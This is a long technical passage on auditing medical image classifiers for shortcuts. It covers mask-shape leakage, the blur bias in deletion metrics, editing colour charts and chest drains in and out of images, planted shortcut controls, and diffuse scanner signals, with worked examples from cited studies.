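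The evidence for reliance on shape is convincing, but calling it a "shortcut" may be too strong. Tinauer and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the black-and-white images still showed brain shrinkage, a real sign of the disease. With the highest threshold, the networks reached 78.0% even with the skull in place, so the images showed much of the useful shape without a brain mask. The experiment can't separate a contour that reveals real shrinkage from one that reflects how the software cut out the brain.

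The same group had raised the problem in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022). Skull-stripping improved their networks' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and controls) by 4.5 to 6.4 points, depending on how they aligned the scans. A logistic regression using only the volumes of the brain, its grey matter and its fluid-filled ventricles reached 82.0%, about the same as the best ordinary network on stripped scans. The networks may therefore have learned little beyond volume.

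*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* explains the same improvement differently. Skull-stripping raised its accuracy on MRI from 78.2% to 82.0%, which it attributes to the removal of noise and irrelevant features. That could be right, but a more informative brain outline could produce the same gain. Training a network on the brain masks alone would show how much the outline could contribute.

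Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks used brain shape to classify scans from several databases even when shape should not have been clinically relevant. Standard preprocessing usually shifts, rotates, stretches and shears the whole brain to fit a template, which leaves local differences in its outline. The researchers instead warped the scans so that the brain contours matched, which removed the effect.

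Warping a brain to a template doesn't always remove the information in its shape. In the 2025 Alzheimer's study, Tinauer and colleagues warped every scan to a standard brain, but the black-and-white versions still predicted the diagnosis. An auditor should test the masks again after alignment. Matching the contours exactly is safer for diseases that don't change the brain's shape, because it can hide real shrinkage at the brain's surface.

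### ROAR's bias towards blurry maps

The shape of a mask can also distort a test without revealing the class. A solid hole usually destroys more information than the same number of scattered pixels, so a saliency map with smooth, blob-like regions may score better on a deletion test just because of its texture.

Song and colleagues demonstrated this with two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One kind removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle. They retrained a network for each kind and each removal level, with these accuracies:

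| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

ROAR would rank the rectangle far above the scattered pixels, even though neither kind of mask uses any information from the classifier. A saliency map that brought accuracy down to 0.40 with half the pixels removed would look excellent compared with the scattered pixels but poor compared with the rectangle.

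Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps slightly before using them to remove pixels. They tested three datasets, nine kinds of map (including random and edge-filter baselines) and three removal levels, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. ROAD's interpolation is meant to hide the hole left by the removed pixels, but it can't restore a bird when those pixels form a solid region covering it.

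The blur used neither the photographs nor the classifier, so it can't have added information about either. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. Song and colleagues' two-pixel example shows in detail how the ROAR score can still improve:

1. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel.
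2. There are two models. The map for model A gives the pixels scores of 2 and 1, and the map for model B gives them 1 and 2. Anyone who sees the map can tell which model it describes.
3. The auditor removes the higher-scoring pixel and retrains. For model A this removes the label, and accuracy is 50%. For model B the label remains, and accuracy is 100%. The average is 75%.
4. Now the auditor processes both maps in the same way, replacing the first score with the sum of the two and the second with slightly less than that sum. Both maps become 3 and just under 3.
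5. Removing the higher-scoring pixel now always removes the label, so the average accuracy falls to 50%.

The processed maps therefore get the better ROAR score, although they are now identical and can't tell anyone which model they describe.

Unlike in the example, blurring may make a map rank pixels more accurately if it removes mostly noise, just as averaging several noisy measurements can give a better estimate. So some of the 76 improvements could be genuine. This explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangles, which had no signal to recover.

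Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's total variation alongside its ROAR score. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, so it is low for blurry maps. Before any blurring, it accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between the methods, depending on the dataset and removal level.

None of these datasets was medical, so the size of the bias on X-rays or scans is unknown. The bias probably matters when an auditor compares coarse Grad-CAM maps with speckled Integrated Gradients maps. Averaging both maps over the same grid of patches before ranking anything would make the comparison fairer. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM in Song and colleagues' tests, probably because its maps were already coarse.

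### Controls for the shape of the mask

Training a classifier on the masks alone is the most direct test for leakage. The auditor replaces every masked image with a white hole on a black background, keeps the same patient split and trains a network to predict the diagnosis. The auditor can also calculate the AUROC of the hole's area, height, width and position separately, which takes no training and may show which of these leaks the diagnosis.

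Suppose a network has an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia on chest X-rays with the lungs masked out. If the mask-only classifier scores 0.51, the lung outlines are unlikely to explain the result. If it scores 0.72, they could explain nearly all of it, and the auditor can't conclude that there is a shortcut in the background. Subtracting one AUROC from the other doesn't measure the background's contribution, because the outlines and the background may contain the same information. The patient's sex, for example, affects the shape of the lungs and can also be visible in the rest of the chest.

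A high mask-only score means that the mask hasn't removed all the evidence it was supposed to remove. It doesn't prove that the classifier is at fault, because the mask's shape can be real evidence of disease, as when an effusion clips the corner of a lung.

Bounding boxes remove the detailed outline, but a box fitted to each patient still reveals the height and width of the region. An effusion that shortens the visible lung would also shorten its box. The auditor can avoid this by using one box, fixed in size and position, that is large enough to cover the region in every image. The mask is then identical for every patient, so I(C; M) is exactly zero. However, a box this large also hides much of the surroundings, including devices and markers the auditor may want to test.

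Swapping masks between patients keeps realistic outlines while breaking their link with the diagnosis. The auditor takes a network trained on images without the lungs and tests it on healthy and diseased X-rays, using outlines from other patients of both kinds. These average outputs are invented:

| | Outline from a healthy patient | Outline from a diseased patient |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy X-ray | 0.30 | 0.55 |
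| Diseased X-ray | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Changing the outline raises the output by 0.25, while changing the X-ray raises it by 0.05, so the network relies mostly on the mask. Each X-ray should be paired with another person's outline, even when both people have the same diagnosis, so that poorly fitting masks affect all four groups equally.

A borrowed outline may leave part of the patient's own lungs visible. Choosing donors of the same sex and similar build and widening every outline by the same margin both reduce this problem. The auditor should also check how much lung remains uncovered in each group, because a difference would also leak information about the diagnosis.

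For grading heatmaps, a random baseline made of patches of the right size can still be more scattered than the map's mask, so it should match the mask in both area and compactness. One measure of compactness is

4π × area / perimeter²

which is 1 for a circle. A solid block of 10 × 10 pixels has an area of 100 and a perimeter of 40, so it scores 0.79. A hundred isolated pixels have the same area but a combined perimeter of 400, and score 0.008.

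The easiest way to match the heatmap mask's area and compactness is to move the mask to a random position, or to rotate or mirror it, while keeping it inside the body. Using another patient's heatmap mask is a stricter test, because it also tends to cover the places where the saliency method usually puts its highest scores. If deleting the pixels under a patient's own mask lowers the output no more than deleting those under borrowed masks of similar area and compactness, the saliency method may be marking the same part of every image, regardless of what the classifier used in that patient.

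## Removing and inserting visible artefacts

An auditor who already suspects a particular object, such as a colour chart or a chest drain, doesn't have to delete a whole organ or follow a heatmap. It is more direct to edit that object alone and see how the existing classifier responds:

1. Sort the test images into four groups, by whether the patient has the disease and whether the object is in the image.
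2. Remove the object from the images that contain it and fill the gap with whatever would normally be there.
3. Insert the object into images that lack it, at a realistic size and position and clear of the lesion or organ.
4. Run the classifier on each original and its edited copy, and record the change in probability and whether the decision crosses the classifier's threshold.
5. Run a control for each edit. For removal, fill an equal area of ordinary tissue. For insertion, fill the area that the inserted object covers.

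The average signed change shows whether the object raises or lowers the output. The average absolute change does not, and it is never quite zero because any edit moves the output a little. The share of flipped decisions is the easiest figure to explain to a hospital, but it depends on how close the outputs were to the threshold.

Removing and inserting an object can give different results even when the object always has the same effect on the logit. Suppose a colour chart lowers a skin classifier's logit for cancer by 3. A benign lesion with a chart has a logit of −5, or a probability of 0.007. Removing the chart raises the probability to 0.12, and the decision stays benign, so an auditor who only removed charts would find no flipped decisions. A malignant lesion without a chart has a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73. Inserting a chart lowers the probability to 0.12, and the classifier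 misses the cancer.

Classifiers also combine cues. If a classifier responds to either the chart or the lighting of the clinic that uses it, removing the chart may not change the output, but inserting it into an image without that lighting does. If a classifier needs both a drain and a pocket of air to report a pneumothorax, removing the drain lowers the output, but inserting one into an image of a healthy chest has little effect. Removing an object shows how much the existing results depended on it, and inserting it shows what could happen when it appears with a different diagnosis.

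### Colour charts in skin photographs

The study by Nauta and colleagues is a good template for this kind of audit. Colour charts, which are calibration patches, appear in 46% of their benign images and none of the malignant ones. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, with a threshold of 0.4 for calling a lesion malignant.

To remove the charts, they fine-tuned an inpainting network on images without charts, using elliptical holes near the edges of the photographs, so the network learned to fill such holes with skin. The masks came from an earlier study that had located the charts by colour, and some left part of a chart uncovered. The researchers widened every mask by about four pixels on each side to keep the network from restoring the chart.

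They then checked whether inpainting alone changed the classifier's outputs, by filling random ellipses in test images that had no chart. Sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions classified as malignant) fell from 0.902 to 0.870, and specificity (the share of benign lesions classified as benign) rose from 0.537 to 0.559. Most outputs barely changed, and the small drift was towards benign. Removing a chart should push the output towards malignant, so this drift would make the removal test slightly understate the chart's effect.

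A few images did show large drops in the probability of cancer. In many of them, the ellipse covered part of the lesion. In some, it covered a ruler. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, so the classifier may be using them as a second shortcut.

The table gives the main results for this classifier and for one that they retrained after inpainting the charts in the training images.

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
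|---|---|---|
| Specificity on benign images with a chart | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Specificity after removing the chart | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Decisions flipped by removal | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity on malignant images | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Sensitivity after inserting a chart | 0.191 | 0.512 |
| Decisions flipped by insertion | 69.5% | 33.5% |

Removing the chart raised the original classifier's predicted probability of cancer in 99.7% of the benign images, by an average of 0.268. Most decisions did not change, so the classifier could usually recognise these lesions as benign without the chart.

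To test insertion, the researchers cut charts out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, discarding any in which the chart overlapped the lesion. On the remaining 361 images, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, so it missed about four cancers in five. The paper says that 69.5% of the predictions that were first correct became incorrect, but that figure equals the fall in sensitivity, so it must be a share of all 361 images. The share of correct predictions that became incorrect was about 78%.

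The pasted charts might have hidden useful parts of the images, so the researchers also inpainted the areas the charts had covered. This caused no comparable fall, which means the charts themselves changed the decisions.

The charts also inflated the classifier's overall specificity. It was 0.750 on the full test set, but 0.999 on benign images with charts and 0.537 on those without. Removing the charts lowered specificity on the chart images to 0.788, still well above 0.537. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the charts tend to appear beside lesions that are more obviously benign. The images may also contain other traces of the clinics that use charts, which would remain after the charts were removed.

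### Why the retrained classifier still failed

Removing charts hardly affected the retrained classifier, but inserting one still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Its training images contained no intact charts, so it had no opportunity to learn to associate charts with benign cases. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the charts were unfamiliar, which can make a network's output unreliable.

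The inpainting may also have contributed. Only benign training images had their charts inpainted, so the network could have learned to associate inpainted skin, or any remnant of a chart, with benign lesions. The researchers saw little evidence of this, but inpainting random areas lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 0.075, compared with 0.032 for the original, as expected if the retrained classifier had learned such a link.

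An insertion result alone therefore can't prove that a classifier learned a shortcut in training. The evidence is stronger for the original classifier because its training images included charts and removing them also changed its output. In other audits, auditors could distinguish a learned shortcut from an effect of novelty by inserting an unfamiliar object of the same size as the chart, such as a plain grey disc. If the disc changes as many decisions as the chart, novelty is probably the cause.

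The reason hardly matters for a clinic that uses charts, because the retrained classifier would still miss nearly half the cancers photographed beside a chart. It would probably be safer to add charts to the malignant training images until they are as common there as in the benign ones. The network would then train on images with charts, but a chart's presence would not help it predict the diagnosis.

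### Chest drains and pacemakers

Drains and pacemakers are harder to remove cleanly than colour charts, so many audits compare patients with and without them. In one such comparison, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The drains might explain the gap, but patients who need a drain may also have a larger pneumothorax that is easier to see.

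Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the same NIH collection when they trained a simple classifier on features from MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and reports. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They appear to have calculated each figure within its own group. If so, the drain couldn't help the classifier rank patients, because either every X-ray in a group had one or none did. A small gap would then be weak evidence that the classifier ignores drains. Comparing diseased patients without a drain to healthy patients with one would be more revealing, because a classifier that relies on drains will tend to rank them in the wrong order.

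The drain labels are another weak point. For patients without a pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a neural network, and three of the five images they inspected had a drain that the network had missed. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also uses a network to label drains in CheXpert. That network had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 images, so the researchers kept only X-rays with very high or very low scores. This selection makes the labels more reliable but probably favours obvious drains, which could make a classifier seem more dependent on drains than it is for ordinary patients.

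The same work tests its classifiers on equal numbers of images from the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, so the presence of a drain does not help predict pneumothorax in the test set. However, the test set has only 100 images, so a network that guesses at random could score anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61.

### Editing devices with diffusion models

Weng and colleagues' diffusion method can add devices as well as remove them. In one X-ray, removing a pacemaker lowered a disease classifier's output from 0.80 to 0.19.

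To test whether such edits measure reliance correctly, they trained classifiers on data in which they controlled how closely the device and the disease were linked. In the most extreme training sets, every diseased patient had the device and no healthy patient did. In the intermediate sets, 75% of diseased and 25% of healthy patients had it, and in the balanced sets, half of each group did. The table shows how the classifiers' outputs changed on balanced test images.

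| Diagnosis and object | Diseased training images with the object | Average absolute change | Average change on removal | Average change on insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
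| Skin cancer, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The absolute change grows with the strength of the link in the training data, as expected. But for pacemakers it is 0.12 even when there was no link to learn, so the 0.15 in the intermediate case looks unremarkable. The signed change on removal distinguishes these two cases much better, at −0.14 for the intermediate link and +0.01 for no link.

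Removing drains barely revealed a shortcut that the researchers had built in deliberately. The classifier trained on the most extreme drain data had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same imbalance and 0.65 on balanced ones, so it clearly relied on drains or something that accompanies them. But removing the drains lowered its output by an average of 0.04, while inserting them raised it by 0.22. The edits may have left parts of the drains behind, or the classifier may have used other tubes and dressings that patients with drains tend to have. For pacemakers, removal had the larger effect, so an auditor can't know in advance whether removal or insertion will be more sensitive.

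A generator can change the disease along with the device. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data have enlarged hearts, it may enlarge the heart when it adds a pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the network that guides the edits on diseased patients only and by limiting the edits to a small area. An auditor should also measure the heart's width before and after the edit.

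*PRISM* (2025) edits chest X-rays according to written instructions, such as to remove medical devices. A classifier for both devices and diseases still reported devices after they had been removed. The paper attributes this to the correlation between devices and pleural effusion in the training data, although an incomplete edit could have the same effect. After retraining with edited images, the classifier correctly reported that the devices were gone. It may have learned to recognise devices better, or to treat traces of the generator as a sign that no device is present. Running the generator on X-rays without removing anything would help distinguish these explanations.

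*RoentMod* (2025) makes the reverse edit by adding a disease to a real X-ray. This would complement the drain test. If adding a convincing pneumothorax without a drain barely raises the classifier's output, the classifier probably depends on the drain.

### Planting a shortcut as a positive control

When a deletion test detects no reliance on artefacts, the classifier may not rely on them, or the test may be too weak. A positive control helps to tell which. The auditor adds an artificial mark to the training images of one class, trains a network of the same design and confirms that it relies on the mark. The deletion test should then detect that reliance. For a negative control, the auditor adds the mark equally often to both classes, and the test should detect no reliance on it.

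Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, confirm that a network relies on a mark with an insertion test. They take unmarked images that the network assigns to other classes, insert the mark, and measure the share that switch to the marked class. They treat the network as reliant on the mark if the share is above 0.85 and as free of the shortcut if it is below 0.1. On Nauta and colleagues' malignant images, the equivalent shares are about 0.78 for the original classifier and 0.39 for the retrained one, so real classifiers can fall between the two limits.

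The planted mark should be about as large, as visible and as closely linked to the diagnosis as the suspected one. Planting it on every diseased image makes the test too easy if the suspected mark appears in only 75% of them.

*When Explanations Lie*, a 2026 tutorial, adds a bright square to a corner of children's chest X-rays, top left for pneumonia and bottom right for healthy lungs. A network trained with the squares correctly classified every marked test image but only 67.1% of the unmarked ones, compared with 87.5% for a network trained without the squares. In one pneumonia image, covering the square with grey reduced the predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.00 to 0.40. The table shows how five saliency methods performed on that image.

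| Saliency method | Share of the map inside the square | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 0.296 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57% | 0.864 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.886 |
| Gradient | 26% | 0.897 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.781 |

Occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another, found the square perfectly. Grad-CAM missed it when judged against a uniform map, which would have put 1.6% of its total in the square because the square fills 1.6% of the image. Yet Grad-CAM had the second-best deletion score. Its coarse map may have scored well because the test removed solid regions instead of scattered pixels, but this is a single image.

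Planted marks can also expose a bad choice of replacement pixels. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) report deletion curves that located pen marks linked to skin cancer. However, their network also classified the all-white baseline image as malignant with 100% confidence.

A shortcut inserted for one diagnosis can also affect others. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a network that produces its own explanations, trained on CheXpert images with the text "CXR-ROOM1" added to the cardiomegaly cases. The text appeared clearly in the network's overall explanation for cardiomegaly and faintly in its explanation for oedema (fluid in the lungs), which often accompanies heart disease. After inserting a mark, an auditor should therefore check the output for every diagnosis.

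### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Targeted editing requires knowing which artefact to test, and saliency maps are an unreliable way to find it. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to X-rays of children's hands and compared four saliency methods with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for a network that relied on the tag, but still between 0.46 and 0.61 for one that didn't. Guided Backprop was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to highlighting it when the network didn't rely on it. All the methods did poorly with a blurred background.

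They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. Telling people about possible shortcuts led only those using TCAV to clearly reject the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV tests how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names.

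*Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023) tested six methods on three kinds of artefact planted in chest X-rays and reached a more optimistic conclusion, that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither method, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Finding a known, planted artefact is also easier than noticing an unfamiliar one.

Comparing many heatmaps at once can help reveal artefacts. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, grouped the heatmaps of melanoma images and looked for unusual clusters. This revealed a black ring they had added around some lesions to imitate the view through a microscope, but not rulers, whose position varies between images. Grouping the images by which internal features mattered to the network revealed both. Looking for outliers can still fail when a shortcut is so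 common that the network normally relies on it, as happened with a timestamp added to endoscopy images.

Pahde and colleagues then corrected the networks and tested the correction by inserting the artefacts. One method suppresses the artefact's internal signal whenever the network seems to detect it. After this correction, adding the timestamp to images of every class lowered accuracy only from 0.97 to 0.92, but adding the ring lowered it from 0.87 to 0.60. The heatmaps showed a similar difference, with the timestamp's share of their total falling from 45% to 19% and the ring's from 53% to 42%. The same internal signals also identified X-rays with pacemakers that the existing labels had missed, which would help with the labelling problem in drain audits.

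Generated images can also suggest which artefacts to test. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) shows a chest X-ray that a generator altered until a classifier no longer detected pleural effusion. The largest changes were around the medical devices, not around the fluid. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist looked for objects such as catheters in synthetic X-rays of each disease, and the same objects were also common in real X-rays of patients with that disease. This method identifies possible shortcuts in the dataset, but not which of them a given classifier uses.

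*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI agent to help find artefacts worth testing. In the classifier's training data, every pneumothorax appears with a drain. A separate network breaks the classifier's internal representation of the X-rays into individual features, and the agent examines the image areas where each feature responds most strongly. It scores each feature from 0, for clear evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, for a device, border or other spurious cue. The auditor can then remove and insert the objects behind high-scoring features to test whether they change the diagnosis.

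## Scanner signals spread across the whole image

A scanner's noise texture, sharpening, contrast curve and resolution affect every pixel, including those that show the disease, so no mask can separate these signals from the pathology. An auditor can remove a colour chart or a chest drain and leave most of the image intact, because these objects have outlines.

Suppose a hospital uses its noisier X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and a pneumonia classifier learns to measure only the noise in the lungs. A faithful heatmap marks the lungs, and deleting pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them produces a steep curve. The AUROC falls to 0.5 when the auditor removes the lungs and stays high when only the lungs remain. A classifier that relied on signs of pneumonia would give the same results.

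Heatmaps also miss shortcuts based on overall brightness. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, darkened half of a set of animal photographs, lightened half of a set of vehicle photographs and trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. The networks' AUROC was 0.97 on photographs altered in the same way and 0.64 when both alterations were equally common in the two classes. They then measured how much importance five saliency methods gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. For four of the methods, this importance depended on the brightness of the test photograph and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut.

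### The CheXpert pattern

A signal spread across the whole image would explain the CheXpert results described earlier, in which networks did well without the lungs but gained nothing from added background. Such a signal could come from the scanner, but age, sex and the X-ray's projection also affect the whole chest. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues don't describe restricting the CheXpert images to one projection.

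They compared grey-level histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness, for 1,000 pneumonia patients and 1,000 controls from each collection. In the Spanish and RSNA collections, the background histograms formed clusters that came mostly from patients or mostly from controls. CheXpert showed no obvious clusters, so a simple difference in brightness probably doesn't explain its result. Differences in texture or sharpness could still explain it, because a histogram doesn't record how pixels are arranged.

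An auditor can check for a diffuse signal by training separate networks on small patches from the shoulder, the abdomen and the lung. If each does nearly as well as a network given the whole image, the signal is spread across the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern for patients' self-reported race. Networks could usually predict it from one ninth of a chest X-ray almost as well as from the whole X-ray.

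Achara and colleagues compare heatmaps instead. They rank image regions by their importance to three networks: the classifier under audit, a classifier trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts the suspected attribute. Correlations between the rankings can distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. On medical images, they tested the method with sex as the attribute, not the scanner. The method also depends on heatmaps that respond to what the network learned.

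### How well networks recognise scanners

Networks recognise scanners extremely well. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) identified the scanner model from hip X-rays with an AUROC of 1.00 and the manufacturer with 0.98. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) studied 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. They identified the scanner with an AUROC of 0.995 from handcrafted image features and 0.998 from the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network.

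Some of this success may come from differences between patients. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network to recognise which of 41 sites a brain MRI came from, with 85% accuracy. They then replaced each scan with a map of how much each point had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain. These maps contain no brightness values, but accuracy was still 54%. Scanners can distort shapes, but sites also recruit people of different ages, and age changes the brain's shape. When the researchers randomly assigned scans to ten artificial sites, accuracy was about 10%, as expected from guessing.

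Scanning the same object on different scanners removes the differences between patients. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) does this with a phantom, an artificial body that doesn't change between scans. Features from the phantom's images still cluster by manufacturer and scanner model.

A classifier may recognise the scanner without using it for the diagnosis. Pritha and colleagues compared 13 sets of features and found no significant relation between how clearly they revealed the scanner and how well they staged fibrosis on a new scanner (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.21). Training a network to hide the scanner made the scanner harder to identify but didn't improve the network's results on new scanners.

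The hip study offers stronger evidence of reliance. Its fracture classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, or 0.77 on a smaller test set with equal numbers of fractured and unfractured hips. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers chose controls with similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls. It fell to 0.52, no better than guessing, when they also matched the scanner, the department, the priority of the order and other hospital variables.

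These variables cover much more than the scanner, so the result can't be attributed to image texture alone. The classifier was also weak. It applied logistic regression to features from a network trained on everyday photographs, with input images of only 299 × 299 pixels, and may never have been able to detect most fractures. A stronger hip classifier from another hospital kept an AUROC of 0.99 after matching, although its dataset had fewer variables to match on.

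### Removing a property instead of a place

Since a mask can't isolate a diffuse signal, the auditor has to alter one property of the whole image. The steps are:

1. Choose a property, such as fine noise, and remove it from every test image or make it equal across scanners.
2. Train a network to recognise the scanner from the altered images. If it still can, the alteration hasn't removed all of the scanner's signal.
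3. Run the existing classifier on the altered images and record the change in its outputs, separately for each scanner and diagnosis.
4. Ask a radiologist whether the disease is still visible.
5. Train a new disease classifier on the altered images if the question is what the dataset contains.

Each alteration can also remove signs of disease:

| Alteration | Scanner signal it targets | Disease signal at risk |
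|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, which keeps broad structures | Noise and sharpening | Thin lines and tiny calcifications |
| High-pass filter, which keeps fine detail | Exposure and broad shading | Consolidation and large effusions |
| Histogram matching | Contrast curve and exposure | Disease that whitens much of the lung |
| Equal noise and resolution | Differences in dose and pixel size | Small or faint lesions |
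| Harmonising features | Each scanner's average and spread | Disease that is more common on one scanner |
| Re-imaging | Anything that differs between the devices | None, unless the patient has changed |

**Frequency filters.** A Gaussian blur is a simple low-pass filter. If its standard deviation is σ pixels, a repeating pattern with a wavelength of λ pixels keeps this share of its contrast:

exp(−2π²σ² / λ²)

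A blur with σ = 2 leaves less than 1% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, and 95% in one that repeats every 40 pixels. It therefore removes fine noise and preserves an area of consolidation. But a line 2 pixels wide, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, keeps only 38% of its contrast at the centre. If the pneumothorax output falls after the blur, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier was using the noise or the line.

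*Preservation of High Frequency Content for Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Classification* (McIntosh and Marques, 2022) reports that several networks classified chest X-rays better when given extra high-frequency content from the images. This suggests that fine detail helps identify disease, although it could also have helped the networks recognise scanners.

Filtering out one frequency band may not be enough to remove a diffuse signal. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race after a high-pass filter had left no recognisable anatomy, and low-pass filtering didn't reduce performance much unless it was severe. Predictions from images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels were still better than chance. Race isn't a scanner property, but a scanner signal could be just as widespread.

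**Histogram matching** changes an image's grey levels until their distribution matches that of a reference image. In Souza and colleagues' study, site recognition stayed at 85% after matching. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues used a related method to even out contrast on the Spanish X-rays, and their results didn't change either. Neither finding rules out brightness as one of several cues. Matching can also hide disease. If pneumonia has turned most of both lungs white, matching the X-ray to a healthy patient's will darken them.

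**Noise and resolution.** It is easier to degrade the better images than to repair the worse ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 on one scanner and 13 on another, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of √(13² − 5²) = 12 to the cleaner images raises their total to 13. The texture may still differ, because real scanner noise is often correlated between neighbouring pixels.

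Simulated changes to scan settings can be a poor substitute for real ones. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) tested a lung-nodule detector with different reconstruction kernels, the filters that determine how sharp a CT image looks. A simulated change of kernel altered the measured diameter of nodules by about 1 mm, and a real change altered it by 0.27 mm. But the real change shifted a measure of fine texture about eight times as much as the simulated one. Adding noise mainly lowered the detector's confidence in nodules smaller than 6 mm, so an auditor who equalises noise may lose the smallest lesions.

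In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) blur the lungs to weaken texture, shuffle them as 16 tiles to disrupt shape, or halve their brightness, then compare how much the logit drops. They black out everything outside the lungs before each alteration but measure the drop from the whole X-ray, so every drop includes the effect of losing the background. An auditor should instead measure from the X-ray with the background blacked out and the lungs unaltered. The three alterations also differ in strength, so the largest drop doesn't necessarily identify the property the classifier relies on most.

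**Harmonisation.** Standardising a feature within each scanner means subtracting its average for that scanner and dividing by its standard deviation. ComBat, a widely used alternative, makes a similar correction but gives more stable estimates for small groups. In the liver study, the handcrafted features still identified the scanner, with an AUROC of 1.000 after standardising and 0.999 after ComBat, presumably because their distributions still differed between scanners in ways other than average and standard deviation.

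Harmonisation can remove disease signal when one scanner images a higher proportion of ill patients than another. Suppose disease raises a feature from 0 to 10 on both scanners, and 80% of patients on the ward scanner are ill compared with 20% on the clinic scanner. The feature then averages 8 on the ward scanner and 2 on the clinic scanner, although the scanners are identical. If the auditor subtracts each scanner's average from its own patients' values, an ill ward patient scores 2 and a healthy clinic patient scores −2, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 to 4.

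This could explain a result from Pritha and colleagues' second experiment, on lymph-node slides from four hospitals. Standardising the features within each hospital left a linear classifier unable to identify the hospital. But for Phikon, a network trained on pathology slides, it also lowered the AUROC for detecting tumours at a hospital left out of training from 0.977 to 0.929.

Giving the harmonisation method each patient's diagnosis would protect the disease signal, but it would also let the test labels influence the test images' features. *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns more generally about circular reasoning when researchers remove site effects.

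**Re-imaging.** The cleanest test compares two images of the same patient from different devices, because the anatomy and disease stay the same. A hospital can often reconstruct the same raw CT scan twice, with no extra radiation. Soliman compared soft-kernel and sharp-kernel reconstructions of 155 nodules. The detector's confidence didn't change significantly, but 5.2% of the nodules moved into a different size category, which can change the recommended follow-up. This comparison tests only the kernel's effect, since the scanner and dose were the same.

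The auditor also needs repeat images from one device to measure how much the output varies when nothing has changed. If the pneumonia output moves by 0.05 between repeats and rises by 0.30 on the device used for sicker patients, the classifier probably uses that device as evidence of pneumonia.

### When the background corrects the brightness

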